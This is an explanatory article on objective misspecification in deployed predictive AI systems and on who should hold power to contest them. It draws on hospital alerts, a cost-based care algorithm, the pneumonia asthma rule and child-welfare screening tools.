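# Who should hold authority to contest the objectives of deployed AI systems

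## What an AI system's objective is and what it means to contest it

An artificial intelligence (AI) system's objective is whatever its makers build it to predict, rank by or maximise. It includes the training label, which is the recorded outcome that counts as a "yes" in past data, and the time span over which that outcome counts. Hospitals use AI systems to flag patients who may get worse, banks to score loan applicants, and public authorities to allocate care. In each case somebody chose the objective before the system went into use, and that choice can be a mistake even when the system predicts its objective very accurately. Contesting an objective means demanding that the people in charge change it or withdraw the system. Institutions differ considerably in whom they allow to make that demand and in whether anyone has to consider it.

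### From a purpose to an objective

Suppose a hospital wants to help its sickest patients before they get worse. A computer cannot work from that sentence, so people have to turn it into something countable. Kaiser Permanente Northern California, a health system with 21 hospitals, did this for a program called the Advance Alert Monitor, which Escobar and colleagues (2020), in *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration*, describe in detail. It took five choices:

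- **Label.** The model predicts either of two events: an unplanned transfer to intensive care, or a death on the ward, among patients who want resuscitation if their heart stops.
- **Population.** It covers adults on general wards and step-down units (a level between ward and intensive care). Patients already in intensive care get no score, nor do those who have chosen comfort care only.
- **Time span.** It looks 12 hours ahead.
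- **Threshold.** An alert goes out when the predicted risk reaches 8%.
- **Action.** A nurse working remotely reads the chart and, if worried, contacts a rapid-response nurse at the hospital, who assesses the patient and contacts the physician.

The objective consists mainly of the label and the time span. The threshold and the action determine how the hospital uses the prediction.

None of these choices follows from "help the sickest". An unplanned transfer to intensive care depends on how ill the patient is, but presumably also on a doctor's judgement and on whether a bed is free. The label is therefore a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what people care about. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses *Y\** for the outcome that matters to decision-makers, such as medical need, which nobody observes directly, and *Y* for the proxy in the data. A model trained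 on patient records *X* learns to estimate the probability of *Y* given *X*. More data and better statistics can improve that estimate, but they don't bring *Y* any closer to *Y\**.

Doing better on a system's objective can sometimes mean doing worse on the purpose it is meant to serve. For example, enrolling a patient in a treatment program can raise the cost of their care while improving their health, so a model that predicts cost, as one widely discussed care management algorithm did, is predicting something quite different from need. This kind of gap between objective and purpose is called objective misspecification.

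Judging by the research, the gaps come mostly from ordinary work under constraints. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) draws on six months spent with a corporate data science team, whose members negotiated what to predict as they went along and rarely considered ethics explicitly. In one of the paper's examples, an employer wants "good" sales staff but cannot measure what makes someone personable, so it settles for predicted sales figures.

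Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement as Bricolage*, interviewed fifteen data scientists in healthcare and education and heard similar stories. One wanted to predict health complications from diabetes and started with a cardiovascular outcome. When that proved hard to predict, they switched to a measure of kidney function, which was closely related to the data they already had. The project was meant to demonstrate a method, and the same person would have been stricter about a tool for clinical use. Several interviewees had strict cut-offs for predictive accuracy but were flexible about whether the outcome measured what they cared about. Because the sample was small and recruited through the researchers' own networks, the study cannot show how common this is, but it does show how a reasonable person ends up with a questionable objective.

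Kaiser's program seems to have served its purpose. Escobar and colleagues compared hospitals where the alerts were running with hospitals still waiting for them. After statistical adjustment, the risk of death within 30 days of an alert was 16% lower where staff responded to alerts. The rollout was staggered and only the first three hospitals went in random order, so this is weaker evidence than a full randomised trial. The study is useful here because it measured survival at 30 days, which is much closer to the program's purpose than the 12-hour label is. Testing how well the model predicted its label could not have shown whether the program improved survival.

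### Bugs, inaccuracy and wrong objectives

When a system produces a bad result, people tend to say that "the algorithm got it wrong". That can mean at least three things, each needing a different repair.

The first is a bug, where the software or its input departs from what the designers intended. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because her debt-to-income ratio is too high. The bank may have used outdated records, made a clerical error or put the wrong formula into its system. If so, someone corrects the mistake and reruns the application.

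Poor accuracy is a different problem, because the system works as designed but still predicts poorly. At its 8% threshold, Kaiser's model had a sensitivity of 49%, meaning it predicted about half of the deteriorations that occurred. A model can also be accurate in general but wrong about one person. In another of Huang and Grote's examples, a model predicts that a vegan man is at high risk of chronic fatigue because vegan diets often contain less iron. But he has thalassemia, a blood condition in which patients tend to have too much iron, so the pattern does not apply to him.

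A system with the wrong objective can still have clean code and excellent predictions. If Kaiser had used *all* transfers to intensive care as its label, including planned ones after major surgery, the model could have scored very well by picking out patients with scheduled operations. Nurses would then have spent their time reading the charts of patients whose doctors had already planned the transfer. Correcting the records or enlarging the training set would not help. *Designing for Contestation* (2021), which draws lessons from administrative law, asks whether an algorithmic review would produce the same decision again. It would if the fault lies in the objective and the reviewer reruns the same system.

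### Override, adjustment and challenge

Responses to a bad result also differ in how many cases they affect. A case override sets aside the system's output for one person and leaves the system unchanged. For example, a physician makes a case override by examining a patient after an alert and deciding that no transfer is needed. The next patient with the same data will trigger the same alert.

Adjusting a threshold or a coefficient affects everybody, but within the existing objective. If Kaiser lowered its threshold from 8% to 5%, nurses would review more charts and catch more deteriorations, with every patient in the same order of risk as before. Changing a coefficient, which is the weight that the model gives to one input such as a blood test, can reorder patients, though the target remains transfer or death within 12 hours. (The line is less clean for a scoring formula that a committee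 writes by hand, since there the weights may be where the committee expresses what the formula is for.)

An objective challenge is a demand to change the objective itself or withdraw the system. For example, a nurse might argue that the hospital should predict which patients would benefit from a rapid-response visit, instead of which are likely to end up in intensive care. Those may be different patients, because a visit would come too late to help some people at very high risk.

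Institutions can easily offer people a smaller remedy than the one they asked for. Arkansas used an algorithm to set hours of home care for people on Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes. Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026) report in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* that officials made exceptions for individual plaintiffs while resisting an audit or a change to the algorithm. The rules stayed the same for everyone else until the state abandoned the system.

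### The powers a reviewer may hold

"Oversight" can mean anything from reading a memo to switching the system off. The table lists seven powers, roughly from weakest to strongest, with hypothetical examples of each from a hospital that runs ward alerts.

| Power | What the holder can do | In a hospital with ward alerts |
|---|---|---|
| To be informed | Learn that the system exists and what its objective is | Ward nurses learn which outcomes the score predicts |
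| To advise | Recommend a change that others may ignore | A committee suggests looking 24 hours ahead |
| To demand a reply | Oblige those in charge to answer with reasons | Managers explain why they are keeping 12 hours |
| To pause | Suspend the system for a limited time | Alerts stop for a month while staff examine the label |
| To veto a launch | Keep a new system out of use | A ward cannot switch on the alerts without consent |
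| To withdraw | End the use of a running system | The hospital goes back to scores that nurses calculate by hand |
| To rewrite the objective | Replace the label or the time span | The model predicts benefit from a visit instead of transfer |

A veto is the power of a person or body to stop a system from going into use or staying in use, whatever others want. An advisory body is a committee that can make recommendations but cannot stop or change anything.

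The power to demand a reply usually gets too little attention. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) proposes a duty to respond to substantial points, along with a public register of appeals, their outcomes and any resulting rule changes. The duty would not require anyone to agree with an objection, but a manager who has to give reasons in writing may realize they have none. The register would let people who complain see whether others have made the same complaint.

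The order in the table is only approximate. A veto can stop a system from launching, but it expires once the system starts, and some wrong objectives only become visible in use. The power to withdraw lasts longer, but a committee that can only switch the alerts off has to choose between a flawed system and none. Rewriting the objective avoids that choice, but it requires data on the new outcome and someone who can build the new model.

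### Who might hold them

Technical reviewers are the data scientists, statisticians and engineers who check a model's accuracy, data, code and calibration (for example, whether about 8% of patients with a predicted risk of 8% deteriorate). Domain experts, such as doctors, nurses, social workers and teachers, are trained in the work the system affects. Managers pay for the system and usually decide whether it runs. Affected people are those the system makes decisions about, such as patients or benefit applicants, and they live with its mistakes. Elected officials, who answer to voters for public systems, are further removed, as are outside assessors, whom an organisation or a regulator brings in to examine a system independently. Regulators and courts can compel changes within their legal powers.

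Real arrangements mix these groups. *Advance Alert Monitor Program* (2023), from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), reports that clinical and technology teams at Kaiser worked out the alert criteria together, and that physicians, nurses, analysts and performance improvement experts planned the rollout. Kaiser also set up a long-term oversight committee to improve performance, share data and arrange calls between hospitals, but AHRQ mentions no power for the committee to stop the program or change what it predicts. Patients and families discuss their own care plans after an alert, but AHRQ does not list them among the people who designed the system.

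### Contestability

Researchers discuss much of this as contestability, roughly the ability to challenge an algorithmic decision. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation already gives people a version of this, the right to contest certain decisions that a computer makes without human involvement.

Beyond that, there is little agreement on what the word covers. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) analysed 65 submissions to an Australian government consultation on AI ethics. Most submissions described an appeal after the fact, much like an appeal against a human decision. Some proposed widening the grounds for contesting a decision to include the algorithm's design, training data and decision rules. Some proposed class actions or challenges by groups on a person's behalf. One university suggested that challenges to design might need new institutions.

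Huang and Grote define contestability narrowly, as giving a person information that they can use to demand the reversal of a decision about them. They distinguish this from recourse, which is about getting a better decision next time. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) adds that someone seeking recourse regards the decision as correct, while someone contesting it regards it as incorrect. Huang and Grote ask only for evidence strong enough to trigger a review, not evidence strong enough to overturn the decision. That seems the right standard for objectives too, since a nurse who suspects that a label is wrong can rarely prove it without access to the data.

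Huang and Grote treat whether an institution should use a model at all as a separate question, which they call justification. Most challenges to a model's objective fall under this question. They place the burden of showing that a model is reliable on developers and the institutions that use it, and they expect experts to do the checking because laypeople lack the statistical training. This is sensible for reliability but less obviously right for objectives, where a statistician and a ward nurse are both experts and may disagree, and where a patient may know something that neither of them does.

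Disputes often cross this line. Pi and colleagues studied 43 real cases and found that challenges often began with a particular harm, such as an unfair decision, and then expanded to the design of the system or the conduct of the institution behind it. The challengers included affected individuals, public-interest groups, professional and labour groups, and sometimes regulators. In Argentina, critics of a system for predicting teenage pregnancy said it oversimplified a complex social problem. That criticism concerns the system's objective and has little to do with its accuracy. The researchers worked from public sources, so their cases lean towards open conflict. They would probably not include an objection that a doctor raised in a committee meeting and the committee quietly accepted or ignored.

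People who notice a fault in a system may not have the power to fix it. Over four years, the Australian government ran a scheme now known as "robo-debt", which matched welfare payments against tax returns, raised debts automatically and pressed recipients to prove that they owed nothing. Lyons and colleagues recount that an appeals tribunal overturned some of these debts because of problems with the scheme as a whole. The government kept the scheme running, and conceded that it was unlawful and agreed to refund the payments only after a class action. The tribunal's decisions had worked as case overrides, and many of the people who received debt notices never appealed. So for any arrangement, we need evidence of who notices that an objective is wrong, who has the power to change it or stop the system, and whether these are the same people.

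## Why technical tests can pass a system with the wrong objective

Before a predictive model goes into use, technical reviewers usually set aside some of the past data, run the model on those cases and compare its predictions with the records. This comparison produces the standard measures of quality, including accuracy, calibration and discrimination (how well the model ranks people who had the outcome above people who didn't). All of these measures use the recorded outcome, called the label, as the correct answer. The model was also trained to predict the label, so if the label is wrong, the model can score well by repeating the mistake.

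Technical tests catch inaccurate models. Outside researchers found, for example, that the Epic sepsis model, a hospital alert, missed 67% of sepsis cases. But these tests don't check whether the objective is right, including its time span. The UK's liver allocation score counts survival only up to five years, and reviewers could confirm that it predicts five-year survival without learning whether five years is the right limit.

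### A perfect predictor that picks the wrong patients

Suppose a hospital has 200 patients in two equally sick groups of 100. Each treatment costs $1,000. People in group A get all the treatments they need, while people in group B, who live further away and can't easily take time off work, get 70% of them. (The numbers are invented.)

| Treatments needed per year | Patients in each group | Yearly cost in group A | Yearly cost in group B |
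|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | $10,000 | $7,000 |
| 8 | 10 | $8,000 | $5,600 |
| 2 | 80 | $2,000 | $1,400 |

Suppose a hospital has 20 places in a program for its sickest patients, and it fills them using a model that perfectly predicts each patient's cost for the next year. Reviewers find no errors. The model is calibrated overall and within each group, since patients in every group with a predicted cost of $7,000 do cost $7,000. It doesn't use group membership as an input.

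All 20 places go to group A. Ten of those patients need eight treatments a year, while ten people in group B who need ten a year get no place. Ranking by need would have given each group ten places.

Cost equals $1,000 × *a* × need, where *a* is 1 for group A and 0.7 for group B. At any given score, a patient in group B therefore needs 1/0.7 ≈ 1.43 times as much care as a patient in group A. A less accurate model might do less harm here, because random errors would put a few of group B's sickest patients above the cutoff.

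A reviewer who counted places by group would notice the 20 to 0 split but couldn't tell from it whether anything was wrong, because costs would also be lower in group B if its members were healthier. To find out, the reviewer would need some measure of need other than cost. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) proves this point more generally for choosing the best of several options when cheap proxy scores may be biased. For any method that uses only the proxy scores, two possible worlds produce identical data but have different best options. Human audits can distinguish them, though according to the paper, simple averages can stay biased if the scores determine which cases get audited. If our hospital audited only the patients with the highest scores, it would not audit anyone from group B.

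### The care management algorithm

*Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for "high-risk care management" programs, which give people with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more primary care appointments. Ideally, a hospital would enroll the patients who would benefit most. Because benefit is hard to estimate, health systems assumed that the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most, and the algorithm's developers used future cost as a proxy for need.

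Obermeyer and colleagues studied primary care patients at a large academic hospital who were enrolled in certain insurance contracts from 2013 to 2015. Their main sample had 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 White patients. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, excluding race, to predict each patient's total medical spending in the following year. Patients at or above the 97th percentile qualified for the program automatically. The hospital asked doctors to consider enrolling their other patients above the 55th percentile.

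The researchers then compared patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. Laboratory results and vital signs also showed more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anemia among Black patients.

However, the algorithm appeared to work well when judged on cost. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. The gap in health arose because Black patients cost about $1,800 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. They had fewer operations and specialist visits, and more emergency care and dialysis. The paper suggests several reasons, including transport, work, mistrust of the health system and doctors' own biases.

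To estimate how much this gap affected enrollment, the researchers simulated closing it. Wherever a White patient above the cutoff was healthier than a Black patient below it, they swapped the two, repeating this until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' actual health, which isn't available when a model makes its predictions, so a better label would probably raise the share by less.

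A head count would also have been misleading, because Black patients looked overrepresented. They made up 11.9% of the sample but 17.7% of those who qualified automatically. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) claim in *RISED*, a framework for testing clinical AI before launch, that standard parity checks could not have flagged this model. That seems right for checks that compare selection rates or calibration on cost. Obermeyer told Scientific American, in *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, that he hoped makers would audit the "parity of predictions" before launch, but such an audit works only if it uses an outcome other than the label the model was trained to predict.

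### Who found the problem, and how

The hospital was already using these scores in 2013, at least six years before the paper came out in October 2019. In 2016, the Society of Actuaries evaluated ten widely used tools, including this algorithm, and measured their accuracy by how well they predicted cost.

Doctors didn't correct the problem either. They could enroll patients who fell short of the automatic cutoff, but these overrides barely changed the outcome. Of the patients the program enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking at random among people with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and picking those among them with the worst predicted health would have given 26.9%. Enrollment also depended on administrative factors, such as where a patient's doctor practised, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the doctors' judgement.

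The four researchers combined clinical and technical knowledge, with posts in public health, emergency medicine, general medicine, health policy and a business school. They could also see the algorithm's inputs, scores and objective, which makers usually keep secret, and link them to health records. The decisive test was an ordinary calibration check, so the case doesn't show that clinicians catch errors that statisticians miss. But somebody had to think of running the check against illness, and they needed the data to do so.

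### Changing the label

Obermeyer and colleagues next trained three models in the same way, each on a different label. "Avoidable cost" means spending on emergency visits and hospital stays. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
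| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model does best on the outcome it was trained to predict, so reviewers will choose the first model if they judge by cost and the third if they judge by chronic conditions. The table shows the tradeoff between these outcomes but not which one reviewers should use. Moving from total cost to chronic conditions reduces the spending captured by about a quarter and nearly doubles the share of Black patients.

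A later re-audit supports the explanation. *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026) fitted two simple models to the original study's variables, identical except that one predicted cost and the other predicted the number of chronic conditions. The cost model made errors in the same places as the commercial score. Predicting chronic conditions instead of cost substantially reduced the gap.

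The researchers contacted the manufacturer only after finishing their analysis. The manufacturer repeated the work on its own national data, covering 3,695,943 commercially insured patients, and found the same pattern: Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients with the same scores. The two sides then changed only the model's label, to one that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and the excess fell by 84% to 7,758. They planned to build the improvement into a future version, but the researchers had no power to require the manufacturer to do so.

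The paper didn't name the product, but news reports identified it as Impact Pro, made by Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group. Optum called the study's conclusions "misleading" because health systems use many data elements besides cost to select patients, according to Morse in *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm*. It also welcomed the finding that its model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do", in a statement carried by NBC News' *Racial bias found in widely used health care algorithm*. The first reply is stronger because the score was never meant to decide enrollment alone, but the enrollment figures suggest that the other information didn't help much at this hospital. The second reply is true but doesn't address the study's question.

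New York's financial services and health departments had regulatory power that the researchers lacked. They opened an investigation and told UnitedHealth to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it, in a letter quoted in Fox 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*. They acted in response to the published study, so their challenge depended on someone else noticing the problem first.

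### Testing the label itself

Technical reviewers do have some ways to examine a label. Guerdan and colleagues use the term "target variable bias" for systematic differences between *Y\**, the outcome that matters, and its proxy *Y*. They split model-building into two parts. In the measurement part, developers choose a rule for estimating *Y\** from the available records, including past decisions *D*:

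*Ŷ\** = *F*ₘ(*X*, *D*, *Y*)

In the prediction part, developers train a model to predict that estimate from what will be known at the time of use, usually *Ŷ* = *F*ₚ(*X*). Held-out data can test *F*ₚ but not *F*ₘ, because nobody has recorded *Y\**. Using cost as the label means choosing the simplest possible *F*ₘ, which treats cost and need as the same thing. Developers often make this choice without stating it.

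The paper describes four other sources of target variable bias besides a poor proxy. Past decisions can change outcomes. If nurses kept a very sick patient stable last year, for example, the records may make that patient look low-risk. Some outcomes are visible only after certain decisions, as when a court learns whether a defendant is re-arrested only if a judge releases them. Decision-makers may have treated some groups differently, which skews the records. An unrecorded factor, such as how a patient looked to a doctor, may have influenced both the decision and the outcome.

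One check is to train a model on one proxy and see how well it predicts others that domain experts consider reasonable, much as Obermeyer's team did with their three labels. Another is the Oracle Test, a thought experiment in which you imagine a model that predicts the label perfectly and consider what would still worry you. The hospital with 200 patients is an Oracle Test with numbers. The test needs no data or software, but it needs someone who can say why two equally sick people might cost different amounts.

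Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, offers a formal test. A score has discriminant validity if it predicts the outcomes it is supposed to predict better than the ones it is not. The reviewer lists one or more permissible proxies, *Y*₁ to *Y*ₘ, and an impermissible one, *Ỹ*, which might be a sensitive attribute such as race or simply the wrong outcome. All of them are yes-or-no variables. Write *L* for the loss, a penalty that grows as a prediction moves away from what happened. The score passes if there is good evidence that

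E[*L*(*Ỹ*)] > E[*L*(*Y*ⱼ)] for every permissible proxy *j*,

where E means the average over the population. The test works as follows:

1. On separate data, convert the score into a calibrated probability for each outcome in turn.
2. Calculate every person's loss on every outcome.
3. With a single permissible proxy, test whether the loss on the impermissible one tends to be larger. With several, rank the losses within each person and test whether the impermissible one tends to rank worst.

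The starting assumption is that the score fails, so a pass requires positive evidence. Not passing is inconclusive, because the sample may be too small.

Coston tried this test on a model that predicts first-year law school grades from test scores and college grades. The model passed for gender but failed for race, which was the best-predicted outcome for 91% of people, ahead of both measures of grades and passing the bar exam. Some of that is probably an artifact, because 93% of people in this dataset are white and a lopsided outcome is easy to predict. A score containing no information would have an average log loss (a common penalty for prediction errors) of about 0.25 on race, against 0.69 on an evenly split outcome. Calibration doesn't remove this advantage. But the model also did better on race by a measure that doesn't depend on how common an outcome is. It ranked a random white person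 above a random non-white person 89% of the time, but ranked a student with above-median first-year grades above one without only 63% of the time. So the worry about the model looks justified, even if the 91% overstates it.

### Who writes the list of proxies

The test's result depends on which outcomes the reviewer lists as permissible and which as impermissible. In the invented hospital, the score predicts high cost perfectly and high need imperfectly, so it fails if need is listed as permissible and cost as impermissible. If the reviewer treats cost as a fair measure of need, as the actuaries' evaluation in effect did, the test gives no grounds for rejecting the score. Listing race as impermissible might not have helped with the real algorithm either, because its scores were hardly related to race overall. The average percentile was 52 for Black patients and 50 for White patients. A reviewer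 would have had to know something about how people get care to suspect that cost was the problem.

Coston accepts this dependence and says that after repeated failures, developers should use domain knowledge to reconsider how they formulated the problem. Statistical corrections for biased labels have a similar limit. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) notes that existing methods rely on simplifying assumptions, and the data can't confirm an assumption about how labels differ from the true values if those values were never recorded.

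Bellibatlu and colleagues set three conditions for a measure of need that reviewers can use to check a score. It must not be derived from the training label or from the features used to build that label. It must come from outside the data that feeds the model. And a clinician must be able to defend it as a measure of need rather than use of services. They suggest severity scores that nurses record at the time, or deaths after discharge, taken from a separate register. Their framework then compares each group's average score with its average need. Unlike most of the framework's other checks, this comparison can't block a launch. A poor result only prompts the hospital to look for a better measure. That is understandable when the measure is uncertain, but it means a model could pass every binding test with the wrong objective.

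Even the health label that Obermeyer and colleagues used can miss illness, because a chronic condition enters the records only after someone diagnoses it, and people who have trouble getting care are more likely to go undiagnosed. The researchers could partly check this against blood tests and blood pressure readings, but those also require a visit. A doctor or nurse at a clinic with long waits may know which illnesses are missing from the records, while a data scientist using those records would see only a patient with few conditions.

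## What domain experts notice and what they miss

Doctors, nurses and social workers know things about the people they serve that never reach a database, and they sometimes catch wrong objectives that technical reviewers miss. This happens mostly when a system produces something absurd or when its stated purpose differs from their actual work. They do much worse when an error is small for each person but affects a whole population, or when the system relies on a proxy that their own profession has used for years. A major gap in the evidence is that no published study seems to have given domain experts and technical reviewers the same wrong objective and counted who noticed.

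### The asthma rule

The best-known example dates from the mid-1990s, when a US research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die. The plan was to admit patients at high risk to hospital and treat the others at home. The most accurate model was a neural network, whose workings nobody could read. On one dataset it had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, an older statistical method. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who survived.)

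The project was also testing a system that turned the same data into plain if-then rules. One strange rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, recalls that the modellers took this to the project's doctors, who said the pattern was probably real. Asthma is a serious danger to someone with pneumonia, so hospitals usually admitted these patients at once, sometimes straight to intensive care. The patients probably also sought help sooner. This early care worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

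The label, then, was death under the care that patients had received in the past. To decide whom to send home, a hospital needs to know who would die *without* that care. Some invented numbers show the difference:

| 100 patients in each group | Usual care | Deaths with usual care | Deaths if sent home |
|---|---|---|---|
| With asthma | Intensive care | 5 | 20 |
| Without asthma | Ordinary ward | 11 | 13 |

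A model trained on past deaths predicts that 5% of the asthma patients will die, against 11% of the other patients. Suppose each group has 100 patients and the hospital has room for only one group. If it follows the model, it sends the asthma patients home and 31 people die (20 with asthma and 11 others). If it admits the asthma patients instead, 18 people die (5 with asthma and 13 others). Both predictions are correct, and the objective is wrong only for the hospital's purpose of deciding whom to admit. Caruana points out that the same predictions would suit an insurer that wants to know how much money to set aside for patients' future care.

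By Caruana's account, anyone could see that the rule was odd, and the modellers did. But they needed the doctors to explain the error, and without that explanation the team might have dismissed the rule as noise or treated it as a discovery.

The team then decided against using the neural network on patients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that they knew several ways to repair the asthma problem but worried that they couldn't tell what else the network had learned. They chose logistic regression instead. It also treated asthma as protective, but someone could change that weight by hand.

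They were right to worry. Some twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues used data from 14,199 of the pneumonia patients to train a newer kind of readable model, with graphs showing how each input raises or lowers the predicted risk. Asthma looked protective again, and so did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, probably for the same reason. The doctors of the 1990s presumably knew how quickly hospitals treat people with chest pain, but nobody asked them about it because the old system had never produced a rule about chest pain.

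A readable model also lets doctors correct the error by redrawing the graph for asthma so that it adds to the predicted risk. They can be confident that asthma raises the risk, but it is harder to estimate by how much, because the records probably contain very few asthma patients whom doctors sent home untreated.

### Radiologists and the accuracy figures

In *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021) studied how radiology managers at a large US hospital evaluated five AI tools that looked excellent in reported results. They followed 23 managers for 11 months in 2019, observed 31 evaluation meetings and held 22 interviews. The managers were medically trained, and most still read scans every day or every week. The tools estimated the age of a child's bones from a hand X-ray, outlined brain tumours, sorted chest X-rays by urgency, and looked for breast cancer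 in mammograms and ultrasound images.

At first the managers trusted the same numbers that a technical reviewer would. Radiologists have used AUC for decades to judge their equipment, and the bone age tool had an AUC of 0.989. The managers asked who had labelled the images, mainly to check those people's qualifications. They began to seriously doubt the tools only when they tried them in their own department and all five disappointed them. One manager called the brain tumour tool "atrocious" because it included half the scalp and missed important parts of the tumour.

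So they looked harder at the labels and found problems that a statistician could easily have missed. The radiologists whose readings served as the standard for the mammogram tool had seen only the current image, because the developers wanted to compare people and software on equal terms. In practice, radiologists compare a mammogram with the patient's earlier ones and regard skipping this step as malpractice. The ultrasound tool worked from two cropped images and ignored clinical information that the hospital's doctors considered very important.

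While testing the chest X-ray tool, the managers relabelled an enlarged heart from "abnormal" to "normal", which changed how many patients the tool moved up the queue. This was a small change of objective, and it helped that the people who wanted it were also running the test. They had less freedom to alter the models themselves, because US rules at the time required new approval for any improvement to an approved model. Three of the five tools went forward, including the brain tumour tool, because the managers thought their existing way of measuring tumours was even worse. The future of the two breast cancer tools was less clear.

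In most cases the radiologists judged the tools by whether the output matched the opinion of one or two colleagues, and radiologists often disagree with each other, so the study doesn't show that they knew the right answer. Some of the failures may also have come from images that were messier than the ones the developers had used. By the end, some of the managers were openly unsure how good their own readings were.

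### Immediate safety or risk over two years

Child protection offers a clearer dispute about an objective. Since 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help decide which reports of suspected abuse or neglect to investigate. It works as follows:

1. Someone, such as a teacher or a relative, calls the county's hotline. A call screener takes down the allegation and looks up the family's records.
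2. The tool uses the records to estimate how likely the children are to end up in foster care within two years. It shows a single score from 1 to 20. (The original version also estimated how likely it was that someone would report the children again.)
3. The call screener recommends whether to investigate, and a supervisor decides.
4. If the score for foster care is 18 or more, the county expects an investigation. A supervisor who disagrees has to override the tool and explain why in writing.

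Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, spent about 37 hours observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors. The workers knew surprisingly little about the tool. The county publishes detailed documentation, but it deliberately told its staff very little so that they wouldn't adjust their entries to get the score they wanted. The workers guessed how the tool worked, and were sometimes wrong. For example, they believed that adding people to a report raises the score. Adding parents or alleged perpetrators does raise it, but adding children lowers it.

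The workers' comments about the objective were better founded. Their job is to judge whether a child is safe now, and several said that the risk of removal within two years had little to do with that. One call screener also noticed that the prediction was partly circular, because only the agency can remove a child, so its involvement makes removal more likely. The screener had also heard the county describe the tool as a way to find families who would otherwise be missed, but the high scores often went to families whom the agency investigated every time anyone called.

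The workers also questioned one of the tool's main inputs, the number of earlier reports about a family. Parents in custody disputes sometimes report each other repeatedly, which raises the score without being much evidence of danger to the child. People can make criticisms like these without knowing a model's coefficients, if they know roughly what the tool uses and predicts and what they are supposed to decide.

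Little changed as a result. In 2018 the county added the type of allegation as an input, because workers wanted the score to reflect it, but it kept the two-year outcome. Workers could send comments about scores they thought were wrong. Some said they had given up, and that the replies merely explained why the score was right. An internal analytics team also held monthly meetings about how often staff overrode high scores, and several workers took this as pressure to agree with the scores.

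The county can reasonably reply, though, that the designers chose a two-year outcome on purpose, because workers already concentrate on immediate danger and might overlook slower harm. On this view, the workers had found a policy they disagreed with, not a mistake. Some of their colleagues liked the longer view, and all four supervisors said they used the score when unsure. Training in the work helps people see that a tool's purpose differs from their own, but it doesn't settle which purpose the county should follow.

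### A disputed objective that still helped

A randomised trial in another US county partly supports the designers. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2026) tested a tool from the same line of research, which also predicted removal to foster care within two years. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. They could look at the score first, but only for a random selection of families. The sample was 4,681.

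Children later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries where teams had access to the score. This is a strong test because hospital records are separate from the label the tool predicts. The overall rate of investigation stayed the same, so the teams must have done better by choosing different families to investigate. Without the tool, experienced workers had been missing children they could have protected.

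The teams had also been missing a pattern in their own decisions. Even after accounting for differences in risk, Grimon and Mills found that teams without the score investigated Black children at much higher rates than other children. With the score, teams investigated low-scoring Black children about as often as other low-scoring children. Only about 4% of the sample was Black, so this result needs some caution. But a team would struggle to notice this kind of error in a morning meeting, where it discusses one family at a time.

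The teams got these results even though children with high scores were no more likely to be investigated than before. Notes from the meetings suggest that the score prompted people to discuss other things, such as recent changes in a family's circumstances. Grimon and Mills think that workers were asking which children an investigation would help, while the tool could only estimate which children were at high risk. They also estimate that requiring teams to investigate the children with the highest scores would probably have worked less well. That estimate comes from modelling, because the trial had no group in which the score determined who was investigated.

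The trial supports each side in Allegheny on a different point. A two-year prediction can be useful to a team that is free to ignore it. But the trial doesn't support a threshold that staff need special permission to cross, which was one of the things Allegheny's workers objected to.

### Correcting cases without finding the fault

Allegheny's workers seem to have been good at overriding scores, which is easier than changing an objective. After the tool launched, a glitch fed it some wrong inputs, often a zero where the family's records showed something else, so some families got the wrong score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used this glitch to study whether workers could tell when a score was wrong. It compared the score shown with the correct one across 11,802 referrals.

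When the tool flagged a family for mandatory investigation, workers investigated 66% of the time, and when it flagged a family by mistake, they investigated 57% of the time. They were better at spotting scores that were too low. Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, and only around 30% of the others. The investigators who then visited these families tended to agree with the workers. They opened a case for more than half of the families scored too low, compared with 15% of the others.

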